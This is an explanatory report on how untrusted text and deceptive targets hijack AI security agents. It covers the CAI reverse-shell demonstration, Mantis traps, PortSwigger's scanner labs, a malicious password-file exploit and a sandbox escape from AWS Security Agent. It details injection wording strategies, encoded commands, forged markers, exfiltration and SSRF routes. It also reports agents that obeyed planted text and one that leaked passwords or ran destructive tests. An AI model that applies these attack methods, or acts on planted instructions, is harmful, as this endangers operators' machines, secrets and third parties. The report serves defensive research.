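# Security risks of AI agents that scan for vulnerabilities or work through untrusted sources

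## How text that an agent reads can take control of it

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools that turn its text into commands, web requests and changes to files. Companies and security researchers now use agents to probe servers for weaknesses, review code, screen software packages, sort bug reports and browse the web. Many of these agents work unattended, with access to passwords and a command line.

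Almost everything such an agent reads is what security researchers call untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's operator can write or alter. This includes web pages, server responses, source code, bug reports and email. An attacker who can write in one of those places can plant instructions there. If the agent follows them as if its operator had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. It is called indirect because the attacker never needs access to the agent itself.

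This weakness, called prompt injection, was known before agents were in wide use. The software developer Simon Willison named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after another programmer showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make the model print a taunt instead of translating it. The damage then was a wrong answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the firm Pillar Security, told a trade conference in 2026 that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions and that the underlying problem is still unsolved.

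### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through, and most agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the operator's request with standing instructions into a prompt. The service that runs the model converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and feeds them to the model. The model then produces more tokens, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and passes the full prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single request from the operator can lead to hundreds of calls.

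A model's context is all the text it is given at one step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, so that the system can reuse earlier computation. A planted sentence that has no effect at the third step is therefore still in the context at the thirtieth, unless the harness has compressed the conversation.

The model only outputs text. The harness carries out any call the text describes, within the limits the operator has set, so anyone who can influence the text can influence the calls.

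### One sequence of tokens

Harnesses mark where text comes from. In the interface Bolin describes, every message in the first prompt has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system to developer to user to assistant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the developer's and the user's prompts as trusted and the results of tool calls as untrusted. But all of these inputs sit in one context, with separators between them, and the model processes them as a single sequence.

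The separators between parts of a model's input are themselves tokens, and the model learns during training to give more weight to text behind some labels than others. This usually works, but text behind the weakest label can still determine the next action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats role labels and delimiters as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard security boundary.

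*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how weak these labels are. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on the activations. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user mainly as user text, even inside a label that marked it as a tool's output. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

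Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because the same words can be an instruction in one context and information in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formalises this by giving a message m in a context C an instruction component ψ_I(m, C), the behaviour it calls for, and a data component ψ_D(m, C), the content to process without acting on it. Both components depend on C, so an email asking for project details is only data if the user wanted a summary of the inbox, but in another context the same email implies a directive to share them. No filter can therefore permanently sort text into instructions and data before the agent starts. The agent also cannot simply ignore every directive it finds because, as Wang and colleagues point out, operators often want it to follow some of them, such as those in a project's configuration file.

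Whether anyone can fix this within current models is an open question. The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one representational space and nothing enforces their separation. It compares these models to ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory and became safer only through a combination of added mechanisms in hardware, runtime and programming languages. If the proof holds, it rules out perfect prevention for models of the present design, but leaves open how often attacks succeed and whether someone can build an architecture that enforces the separation.

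### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers who first encounter prompt injection tend to think of SQL injection, as Willison did when he named it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL where a name belongs can change what the command does, and can even delete the table. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they write the command with a placeholder and pass the visitor's text separately. The database engine then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

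Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, but text in the data slot could still hijack it. Four days after expressing that hope, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time.

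In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database separates instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions or mark passages as data, but they are then adding the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, that developers should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact, and that a language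 model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) are more hopeful. In *Cybersecurity AI*, they compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a web page that the visitor's browser trusts, and the browser runs it. Web developers needed years of dedicated work to bring cross-site scripting under control, and the two expect the same for prompt injection. But David C lists cross-site scripting among the flaws in which code and data differ from the start, and he seems right about this. The work on the web succeeded because developers had a boundary between code and data to enforce.

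### A page about compost

In a hypothetical case, an operator asks an agent to summarise a web page about composting. The model's context holds the harness's standing instructions and this request. The model emits a call to fetch the page, and the harness fetches it and adds its text to the context. The text contains several hundred words on leaf mould and one sentence asking whoever reads the page to send the file notes.txt to an outside address. The context now contains two requests. The model may simply write the summary, perhaps mentioning the odd sentence. Or it may emit a call to read notes.txt and, once the harness has appended the contents, another call to send them to the outside address. It then writes the summary, and the operator sees a good paragraph on composting and has no reason to look further.

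The harm this can do depends on which tools the model has been given. If the agent can only fetch the one page and print text on the operator's screen, the worst it can do is produce a strange summary. If it can also read files but cannot send anything, the contents of notes.txt stay in its context. A shell, which runs any command the model writes, lets the agent both read the file and send it somewhere the attacker can read it, which is called exfiltration. If the file holds a secret (a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on a system), the attacker can then use that system as well.

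Operators can limit an agent from outside with a sandbox or egress control. A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Egress control restricts where a program may send data, usually to a list of allowed addresses. Either could have kept notes.txt from being sent out, but only through the tools it covers. The sandbox Bolin describes applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

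Ye and colleagues measured how often an attack much like this one succeeds. Their agent had a shell and a local file of secrets, its task was to summarise a web page, and the page hid a request to upload the file. Across 100 attacks, plainly worded requests succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. When the planted text imitated a source that the model trusts more, success rose to between 56 and 70% on every model. The models were OpenAI's from 2025, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones. The gap between the two results matters more, because a model that refuses the plain version may have learned to recognise a familiar kind of attack without learning to keep track of where text comes from.

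### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of accident, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

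Hardy argues that no single line of the compiler was wrong. The compiler acted with authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The agent in the composting example is a confused deputy because it uses the operator's access to notes.txt to carry out a stranger's request. The file system allows this because it checks only whether the program is authorised to read the file.

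Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, but did not have one. David C thinks the problem is worse for agents. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because designers can restrict what it may do but cannot make it reliably identify whom it is working for. He suggests estimating the damage by asking what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

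Attackers seem to have noticed that text can take control of an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined software components published for agents and for programmers. Among the suspicious "agent skills", which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do, 26% contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, and none ran code at installation. A vendor has an interest in such numbers, but they fit Hardy's logic that an attacker who can get a program to use the permissions it already has does not need malicious code.

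### What is different about scanning agents

A scanning agent looks for security flaws in a server, web application, codebase or software package. An attacker may own all the material the agent inspects, such as the server under test or the package under review. Such an attacker expects the inspection, can guess what kind of tool will perform it, and may be able to rehearse the attack on a copy of that tool. Someone who plants text on an ordinary web page, by contrast, has to hope that the page is visited by an agent with a compatible task and tools useful to the attacker.

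The agent's task also helps the attacker. The operator of a summarising agent has no use for commands found on a page, so a command there is at least out of place. A scanning agent, however, has orders to follow up anything suspicious, and a hostile server can present a command as evidence of a flaw or as the obvious way to confirm one. In the notation above, the context C now includes an instruction to investigate, which changes what the planted text calls for and makes obeying it look like diligence. Telling the agent to disregard the material doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to read it closely to do its job.

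Scanning agents also tend to have tools that make it dangerous for them to follow planted instructions. Many have a shell, because testing a flaw often means running programs. A planted command that reaches the shell gives the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. Other agents work inside a build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that test, review and publish software when code, issues or comments change. A stranger's comment can be enough to start such an agent, with nobody supervising it and the project's secrets within reach.

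### Hijacked actions and falsified findings

Text that a scanning agent reads can also make it report something false, even if the agent has no tools to misuse. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter gets a wrong verdict. For a scanner, the equivalent is a false finding, such as a report that a malicious package is clean or an alarm about a flaw that does not exist.

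Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, six describe attacks meant to tamper with a score, all against automated reviewers or evaluators. The two papers on attacking hacking agents both describe attempts to hijack the agent's actions. An attacker may be able to falsify an agent's findings without giving it any instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker supplies fabricated or one-sided observations, and the agent reasons from them to the wrong conclusion while still following its operator's orders. A defence that looks only for smuggled commands would not detect these attacks.

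The two harms, hijacked actions and false verdicts, call for different protection. Sandboxes, egress control, and designs that separate the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts all limit what a hijacked agent can do. Rules of thumb about which capabilities to combine, such as the "lethal trifecta" and Meta's "Rule of Two", also address actions. None of these measures ensures that a verdict is correct. A scanner in a sandbox with no network access can still pass a malicious package, and an operator who trusts the report will then install it on a machine without those protections.

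## A penetration-testing agent attacked by the server it was testing

Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester maps the target, scans it, looks for flaws, exploits them, explores how far the access gained extends and writes a report. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) notes that programs have long handled single steps of this work, but a human analyst made the decisions between them. In a penetration-testing agent, a language model makes those decisions and the harness turns them into commands.

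An intruder who already controls the server could attack the testing agent, even if the server's owner commissioned the test and has no obvious reason to attack. So could users who are able to post text on the server. Many testers also examine systems that belong to strangers, such as companies that pay rewards for reported flaws.

In August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed how a hostile server can attack a penetration-testing agent. Their target was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source framework that they say has thousands of users. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI. Rynning, who works for Oracle, had discovered the weakness and reported it.

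### Four steps to a shell

In the demonstration, the agent's task was to test a small web server that the researchers controlled. It first requested the page's headers, the technical details a server sends before the page itself. These were typical of a common Python web server, so the agent noted that the service was legitimate and investigated further.

It then fetched the page itself, where the researchers had planted a passage styled as a system notice. According to the passage, the page had a security vulnerability, and an agent ordered to exploit it should run a certain command, part of which was encoded.

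The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, noted that the command was obfuscated, and used its own shell to decode it. The decoded command opens a reverse shell, a connection from the tester's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands. Because the tester's machine opens the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop it. The agent's context now contained the decoded command, including the address of the server under test, but the agent still treated it as the next step of its work.

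In the last step, the agent prepared to run the command, but the researchers intercepted it. If they hadn't, the server's owner would have had a shell on the tester's machine less than 20 seconds after the first request. According to the agent's log, the session had cost under four US cents when the agent decoded the command.

Another variant led the agent to send its environment variables to the server. These are settings that programs on a machine can read, and they often include secrets. The server received an API key this way. In a different variant, the agent itself wrote a complete reverse-shell program and saved it to disk. That variant only works if the agent can write code, so a more capable model can be more useful to the attacker.

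### Why the data label did not help

CAI already labeled the server's responses with an instruction to treat them as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give several reasons why this failed. The planted passage looked like a system message, and models learn to follow those. The security documentation in a model's training data is also full of discovered flaws followed by the commands that exploit them. They also suggest that the label backfired because the model treated it as evidence that the content was trustworthy. They report no comparison of runs with and without the label, so this last explanation is a guess. A more plausible explanation is that the style of the text outweighed its label, an effect Ye and colleagues later measured inside other models.

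The label was also made of ordinary characters, which an attacker can type too. Two of the published examples contained a forged end marker, which made the rest of the page appear to come from outside the tool's output.

Even if the model had followed a label, the attack might still have worked, because the page described a flaw and CAI's instructions were to exploit flaws automatically where possible.

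### 140 attempts on one framework

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built 14 variants of the attack in seven categories and tried each variant ten times. The attacks succeeded in 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) and took about 20 seconds on average.

| Kind of attack | Variants | Successful attempts | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 2 | 20 of 20 | under 10 s |
| Encoded commands | 4 | 39 of 40 | under 20 s |
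| Commands assembled from shell variables | 2 | 19 of 20 | under 18 s |
| Scripts that the agent saves and runs later | 2 | 18 of 20 | under 30 s |
| Look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 | under 25 s |
| Commands run through Python | 1 | 8 of 10 | under 22 s |
| Instructions in comments | 1 | 7 of 10 | under 15 s |

The paper also claims a success rate of 100%, meaning only that each of the 14 variants worked at least once. The ranking of the categories is rough, since 7 successes in 10 attempts could come from a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The researchers draw conclusions about AI security agents in general, but they tested only one framework, and they break down the results by kind of attack, not by language model.

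It is also unclear whether CAI's existing guardrails were on during the 140 attempts. The paper describes the attempts as attacks on unprotected systems, but elsewhere reports that every variant initially succeeded despite those guardrails. If they were on, the result is worse for CAI than the word "unprotected" suggests.

### Four layers of defence

The researchers then added four layers of protection to CAI. The first is a sandbox that runs the agent's commands in a container, an environment with its own files and processes that the user can discard after each session. The second is in the tool that fetches web pages, which now returns an error if a page matches a known injection pattern and wraps all external content in a more explicit label that marks it as data. The third blocks the agent from saving scripts that decode hidden text and run it. The fourth checks incoming text with pattern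 matching and an AI model, and blocks outgoing web requests that would carry environment variables.

With these layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The protection added 12.3 milliseconds of delay on average and raised processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%.

The zero is weaker evidence than the 128, because the researchers wrote their filters after seeing these 14 variants and then tested the filters on the same 14. An attacker who knows about a filter can reword the planted text. Measuring how much this helps the attacker requires adaptive testing, in which someone revises the attack against the defence. The results also don't show how much each of the four layers contributed. The short delay suggests that simple pattern matching did most of the blocking, since a call to a large language model usually takes much longer.

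Filtering is also harder here than in most agents. A penetration tester routinely opens shells and decodes strings, and an authorised command may differ from a forbidden one only in the address it contains. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath call this "policy proximity" and argue that it undermines every defence that inspects text at runtime. False alarms therefore matter a great deal. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1% but do not describe how they measured it.

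They acknowledge other limits. They call the protection fragile because any new model capability or design change may open a way around it, and they expect a continuing arms race in which the defender has to block every technique while the attacker needs only one that works. They also warn that an attacker who finds a flaw in the container software or the operating system's kernel could escape the sandbox. They conclude that current agents of this kind are "fundamentally unsafe" in hostile environments without comprehensive defences. Alias Robotics has an interest in advertising CAI's protection, but little to gain from publishing that conclusion.

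### Traps for attacking agents

Planted instructions had already served as a defence against criminals who use such agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system called Mantis, which runs fake services with deliberate weaknesses next to a server's real ones. When an agent breaks into a fake service, Mantis hides instructions for it in the reply. In one mode, these lead the agent to open a reverse shell on the attacker's machine. In the other, they send it into a fake file system of infinite depth, where every agent tested kept searching for valuable files and running up its owner's bill.

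Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against three open-source agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers found that instructions worked better when they were written as the last step of a successful break-in than when they told the agent to ignore its orders. The planted text in the CAI experiment relied on the same principle.

Hacking back, or breaking into an attacker's machine, raises legal and ethical problems, as the three researchers acknowledge. They ran their experiments only in isolated environments. A careful attacker can also guard against hacking back by keeping the agent in a sandbox. The researchers used the endless file system to address both problems.

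Newer models are better at spotting such traps. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a published injection on a fake server that asked any attacking agent to state which model it was. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attacked the server in 30 runs and never gave their own name. In all 21 runs analysed for suspicion, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack. The agents still sent 27 messages to the requested address, all of them empty or containing a false name, so recognising the injection did not always stop them from responding. The test used a well-known text word for word, so it is a weak guide to how models handle new injections.

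The same researchers had much more success without an injection. When the fake server required every client to declare its model as a normal step before starting a session, the agents gave their true model in 14 of 15 runs. None of them described the request as hostile during the attack.

Attackers can also adapt. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an agent that looks for signs of a decoy server, then exploits flaws in the decoy to corrupt the intelligence the decoy gathers. Pasquini and Reworr's team report that this agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

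### Deception without instructions

A broader test from June 2026 suggests that the problem shown in the CAI experiment was not limited to 2025, even if models increasingly recognise planted instructions. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source penetration-testing agents, including CAI, and assumed an attacker who controls only the target. They used no Mantis-type injections because they consider them mostly ineffective against modern models.

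One of their fake servers instead offered encrypted password files, the only program that could open them, and a log in which someone had apparently left the password. The agents downloaded the program, inspected it and ran it. The inspection found nothing because the program contained no malicious code. It had the kind of programming error that honest developers also make, and one of the files was designed to exploit that error when the program read it.

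The researchers ran 180 tests, combining three such servers, ten of the tools and six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 176 of them (97.8%), the attacker's code ran in the agent's environment. In the other four, the model declined to begin the penetration test. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, and they tested copies of the tools, made by moving each one's system prompt and main functions into a common harness. They also work for Cracken, a company that publishes a defensive trap based on this technique.

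An attacker who can run code in the agent's container must still break out of it to reach the tester's machine. Three of the 12 tools had no sandbox, and the researchers found a way to reach the machine in ten of the 12, including CAI, even though they assumed that every optional sandbox was switched on. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had worried about undiscovered flaws in container software, but Pasquini and colleagues mostly blame how the developers set up the tools, with weak separation between components and more privileges than necessary. PentestGPT, for instance, kept its configuration in storage that the container could write to, so an attacker's code could run again at the start of every later session.

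An attacker may not even need a server. *Oh Hai AI!* (Vervier, 2026), presented at the TROOPERS security conference, describes an attack through a public code repository. In its scenario, a company has an agent continually test the unreleased version of its application, and the agent also reads the project's public repository for clues. An attacker posts an issue there complaining of trouble with the application's sign-in service and mentions a web address that the attacker controls. The agent takes the address for part of the application and tries to sign in there with the test account's password.

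Vervier's fake sign-in service records passwords, access tokens and one-time codes. It returns plausible errors, such as an expired password, so that the agent tries again. The planted text is a false clue, much like the fabricated observations that Xu and colleagues describe. Vervier insists that this is not prompt injection, because the text contains no instructions to the model.

The risk is hard to avoid because many applications send users to an outside service to sign in, and an agent that refuses to follow cannot test what lies behind the login. A list of permitted services would break tests of custom or internal ones, and the agent's instructions, however they are worded, cannot verify who owns a domain. Vervier therefore advises companies to give the agent test-only accounts, change the credentials after each test and search user-written content for planted references. His slides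 describe a working demonstration and tools for repeating it at scale, but give no success rates for particular products.

A server can also falsify the test's result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ATOBench*, using a deliberately vulnerable web shop. They placed a relay between the shop and the agent that passed on every request unchanged but altered some of the replies. For example, it made a successful SQL injection look like a failed login. The flaw was still there, and the researchers had checked that an agent could still prove it by phrasing the request differently.

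Five models completed 450 runs, half of them with altered replies. The agents found, proved and correctly reported the SQL injection in 44% of runs with unaltered replies but in none with altered replies, even though they typically took 14 more actions in the altered runs. They tried a different approach in 19 of the 75 altered runs, without success. Doubling the time in a separate set of 18 pairs of runs did not help either.

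The rates fell less for two other flaws, from 84% to 58.7% and from 45.3% to 40%. But the comparison is uneven because the relay altered every matching reply for the SQL injection and only the first one or two for the other two.

### Memory and human approval

The damage such deception can do depends partly on the agent's design. In September 2026, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath compared published penetration-testing systems, including nine single-agent systems that all run tools. ARACNE, AutoAttacker, HackSynth and HackingBuddyGPT do so without human oversight, while CHECKMATE, Cochise, PenHeal, PentestGPT and RefPentester keep a person involved. None has full persistent memory, though AutoAttacker, PenHeal and RefPentester have partial persistent memory.

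Newer systems often divide the work among several agents and tend to retain more information. AutoPentest and BreachSeek, for example, both have persistent memory and only partial human oversight. When a false statement from one server is stored in memory, it has longer to take effect. Messages between agents can also carry planted text from an agent that reads a page to one that runs commands.

The survey rates CAI's exposure as high in all six attack categories, from poisoned training data to misuse of tools, partly because CAI supports many models and external tools. These ratings come from published descriptions of each system's design, not from test attacks.

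A human who had to approve each command would probably have stopped the CAI attack, since the decoded command openly connected the tester's machine to the server under test. Approval would help less against the password program, because a careful person could also inspect its code and find nothing malicious. Vervier lists human confirmation among the failed remedies because it defeats the purpose of an autonomous tester.

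Tools also change after researchers describe them. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath list PentestGPT as a system in which a human checks actions before they run. The version that Pasquini and colleagues examined runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, without human approval. They write that none of the 12 tools they examined has a human approval step, although their overview lists an optional one for RedAmon.

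## Web scanners that are logged in and sit inside the network

Penetration-testing agents endanger their operators largely because they have a shell. A web application scanner can work without one, by sending web requests to a site and examining the replies. If requests are its only tool, text planted on the site cannot make it run a program on the tester's machine. But the scanner often has a login to the site and runs inside the company's network, so an attacker who can influence its requests can use that login and network access.

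PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing toolkit Burp Suite, teaches this attack in its online academy. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* explains how it works, and students can carry it out in practice labs on deliberately vulnerable websites, against a scanner that runs on a live language model.

### From fixed checks to a model that reads pages

A conventional scanner works in two phases, which PortSwigger's *Burp Scanner* describes for the company's own product. The scanner first crawls the site by following links, submitting forms and logging in where necessary, and maps what it finds. It then audits the site by sending test requests and examining the results. According to PortSwigger, it finds the parts of each request that the server might process, such as a search term or a cookie, and puts test inputs into them one at a time. For example, it might add a stray quotation mark to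 a search term and check whether the reply contains a database error.

PortSwigger classes such a scanner's checks for SQL injection as intrusive because they carry a significant risk of damaging the application or its data. A page's content can influence the scanner slightly, since the crawler visits the links it finds. But the scanner detects flaws by matching patterns and known signatures, and a comment in plain English matches none of them, so no wording in the comment can give the scanner a new task.

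The same rigidity makes a conventional scanner miss flaws in a site's logic, such as a shop that lets customers apply the same discount twice. An AI-powered scanner logs in, crawls and sends requests like a conventional one, but a language model reads the replies, decides what to test next and writes the requests. The model may find the discount flaw because it can work out what the page is for. It also reads the customer reviews on that page, which enter the same context as its instructions.

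### What one planted comment can do

In the labs, the attacker is an ordinary user who can post comments on a blog. For two of the attacks, the scanner can log in as another user, carlos, to explore pages closed to the public. The attacker posts a comment and starts a scan. The scanner reads the comment as it crawls, and the model may treat the comment as the next step of the test. PortSwigger notes that a direct command is less likely to succeed than text that looks like legitimate work, which fits the results of the Mantis and CAI experiments.

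The goal of PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions* is to delete carlos's account. The scanner is logged in as carlos, who may delete his own account, so its deletion request is authorized. The attacker doesn't need to see the reply. On a real site, the same method could change account settings, or delete other users if the scanner's login had administrator rights.

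To steal data, the attacker also needs a place to read what the scanner has seen. In PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to exfiltrate sensitive information*, the attacker wants carlos's API key, which only carlos can see. The planted comment leads the scanner to look up the key and post it as a new comment on the blog, where the attacker reads it. Limiting the scanner's outbound traffic to the site under test would not prevent this, because the scanner sends the key only to that site.

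PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities* combines prompt injection with an older flaw, server-side request forgery (SSRF). In SSRF, an attacker gets a server to send a request for them, usually to an internal system they cannot reach directly. In the classic form, a website fetches an address the user supplies, perhaps to import a picture, and the attacker supplies an internal address.

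The lab uses a variant called routing-based SSRF, which depends on the Host header. PortSwigger's *HTTP Host header attacks* explains that this header is a mandatory line in a web request that specifies which domain the client wants. Servers need it because many sites can share one network address. Large sites also put a load balancer or reverse proxy in front of their servers to forward each request to the right place. Some of these components rely on the Host header without checking it. According to PortSwigger's *How to identify and exploit HTTP Host header vulnerabilities*, an attacker can then change the header to send the request to a system of their choice, including an internal one, because the proxy can reach much of the internal network.

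Many front-end servers reject a Host header they don't recognise, which stops an outsider, but a scanner inside the network may reach the site by a route that lacks this check. The planted text leads the scanner to request an administrative page with a Host header that points to an internal address. The request reaches the internal service, which may accept it because it comes from inside. The scanner can then post the reply as a comment for the attacker to read. A check on where the scanner connects might not catch this, because the scanner can still be connecting to the site it has permission to test, with only the header changed.

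These attacks let the attacker use the scanner's login and network position, so the damage depends on which account the operator chose and which internal services accept the scanner's requests. The attacker does not take over the operator's machine, whereas the hostile server in the CAI experiment could. Another lab protects the scanner with layered content filters, which an attacker can also defeat.

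### The comparison with cross-site request forgery

PortSwigger compares these attacks to cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In CSRF, a user who is logged in to a site visits a malicious page, which makes their browser send a request to the site. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the site treats the request as the user's own. The browser is a confused deputy in CSRF, just as the scanner is in the labs.

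The comparison with CSRF explains the attack well but is a poor guide to defending against it. Websites commonly prevent CSRF with a token, an unpredictable value that the site puts in its own forms and expects back with each submission. A malicious page on another site cannot supply the token because it cannot read the form. But a scanner can read the form, and Burp's conventional scanner already fetches a fresh token before each request on sites that require one, since it could not test their forms otherwise. An AI scanner that does the same will send a valid token with the attacker's request.

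A hijacked scanner is also more useful to the attacker than a hijacked browser. In CSRF, the attacker can usually trigger a request but not read the reply, because browsers prevent one site from reading another's data. The scanner reads the replies and can act on them, so it can look up a key on one page and publish it on another.

CSRF is more reliable, however, because a browser sends the forged request whenever the conditions are right, while a model may ignore the planted comment or recognise it as an attack. PortSwigger warns students that the live model can be unpredictable, so they may have to rephrase their text or repeat the scan.

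### Four design principles

PortSwigger advises companies to assume that an attacker can take control of the scanner's reasoning, and to restrict its environment and permissions accordingly. It offers four design principles.

One defence is to give the scanner dedicated test accounts, separate from those of real administrators. If the scanner had used its own account instead of carlos's, the planted comment could have made it delete only that account and publish only that account's key. A test account helps less against the internal request, because an internal service may accept any request from the right part of the network, whoever is logged in.

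A test account also limits what the scanner can test, because an ordinary account cannot open the administrator's pages. A test account with administrator rights can open them, but it also lets the scanner delete real users. Companies can avoid this problem by scanning a copy of the site, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends to customers of its own testing agent. AWS says the copy should mirror the real site but contain no live customer data, and the test should not use credentials that work on production systems. It also recommends isolating the copy from those systems, which would limit what a forged internal request could reach.

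A scanner needs a separate account even when the password is hidden from the model. According to PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling*, Burp's feature for generating recorded logins replaces usernames and passwords with placeholders before sending anything to the AI provider. This protects the password, but once the scanner is logged in, its requests still carry the user's authority.

PortSwigger also recommends giving the scanner only the permissions it needs for the current test (least privilege). A scanner that checks public pages needs no login, and without one it could not delete carlos's account or see his key. Restricting the scanner's own network access is less certain to stop the internal request, because the proxy makes the last part of the connection, so the proxy may need restricting too.

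Server-side controls are the main protection against that request. PortSwigger advises enforcing access rules in the application or API rather than relying on the model to refuse. An internal service that requires its own login would reject the scanner, and a proxy that accepts only known hosts would not forward the request. Pasquini and Bazyli attacked penetration-testing agents and similarly conclude in *Red Teaming the AI Red-team* that the model should never decide when to enforce a policy.

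Server-side controls do less to prevent the account deletion or the theft of the key. The site's access rules can work correctly and still allow both, because carlos is allowed to delete his account, read his key and post comments. To stop the scanner, the site would have to require something the scanner doesn't have, such as confirmation from carlos's phone.

The remaining principle is to treat all content that users can modify as untrusted. It applies to all three attacks, since each begins with a comment or review, but it is the least specific. Labeling content as untrusted did not protect CAI by itself, so the principle is more useful for deciding which scans most need the other protections.

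### Commercial scanners

The labs show that these attacks can work, but not how often they would work in practice. PortSwigger built the labs for students to solve, and it gives no success rates for the labs or for commercial products.

The clearest public evidence on a commercial product concerns AWS Security Agent, Amazon's automated penetration tester. In March 2026, *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarised research by Richard Fan, who had found five vulnerabilities in the agent. He described four and withheld the fifth because it was still unfixed.

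AWS requires customers to prove that they own a target before testing it. They can add a record to the site's entry in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, or publish a given string on the site. Fan fooled this check with private DNS records, which apply only inside a customer's own cloud network, and the agent then tested public sites that he did not own. This differs from the PortSwigger attacks because Fan was the tool's user and the victim would have been a third party. According to *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, Fan concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action.

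Fan also injected commands into debug messages to trick AWS's agent into attacking itself, which gave him full control of its sandbox. He then escaped to the host machine and obtained its cloud credentials. The agent has a large set of tools from Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, so it can do much more than send web requests. An agent sold for testing web applications may therefore also expose the machine it runs on.

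Some problems didn't require an attacker to plant anything. Fan found that the agent sometimes tested for SQL injection with a command that deletes a database table. AWS says it instructs the agent to use low-impact tests, such as reading the database version instead of dropping a table. That instruction may be newer than Fan's tests, but an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. When Fan built an application that exposed user passwords, the agent copied them unredacted into its report, where anyone with access could read them.

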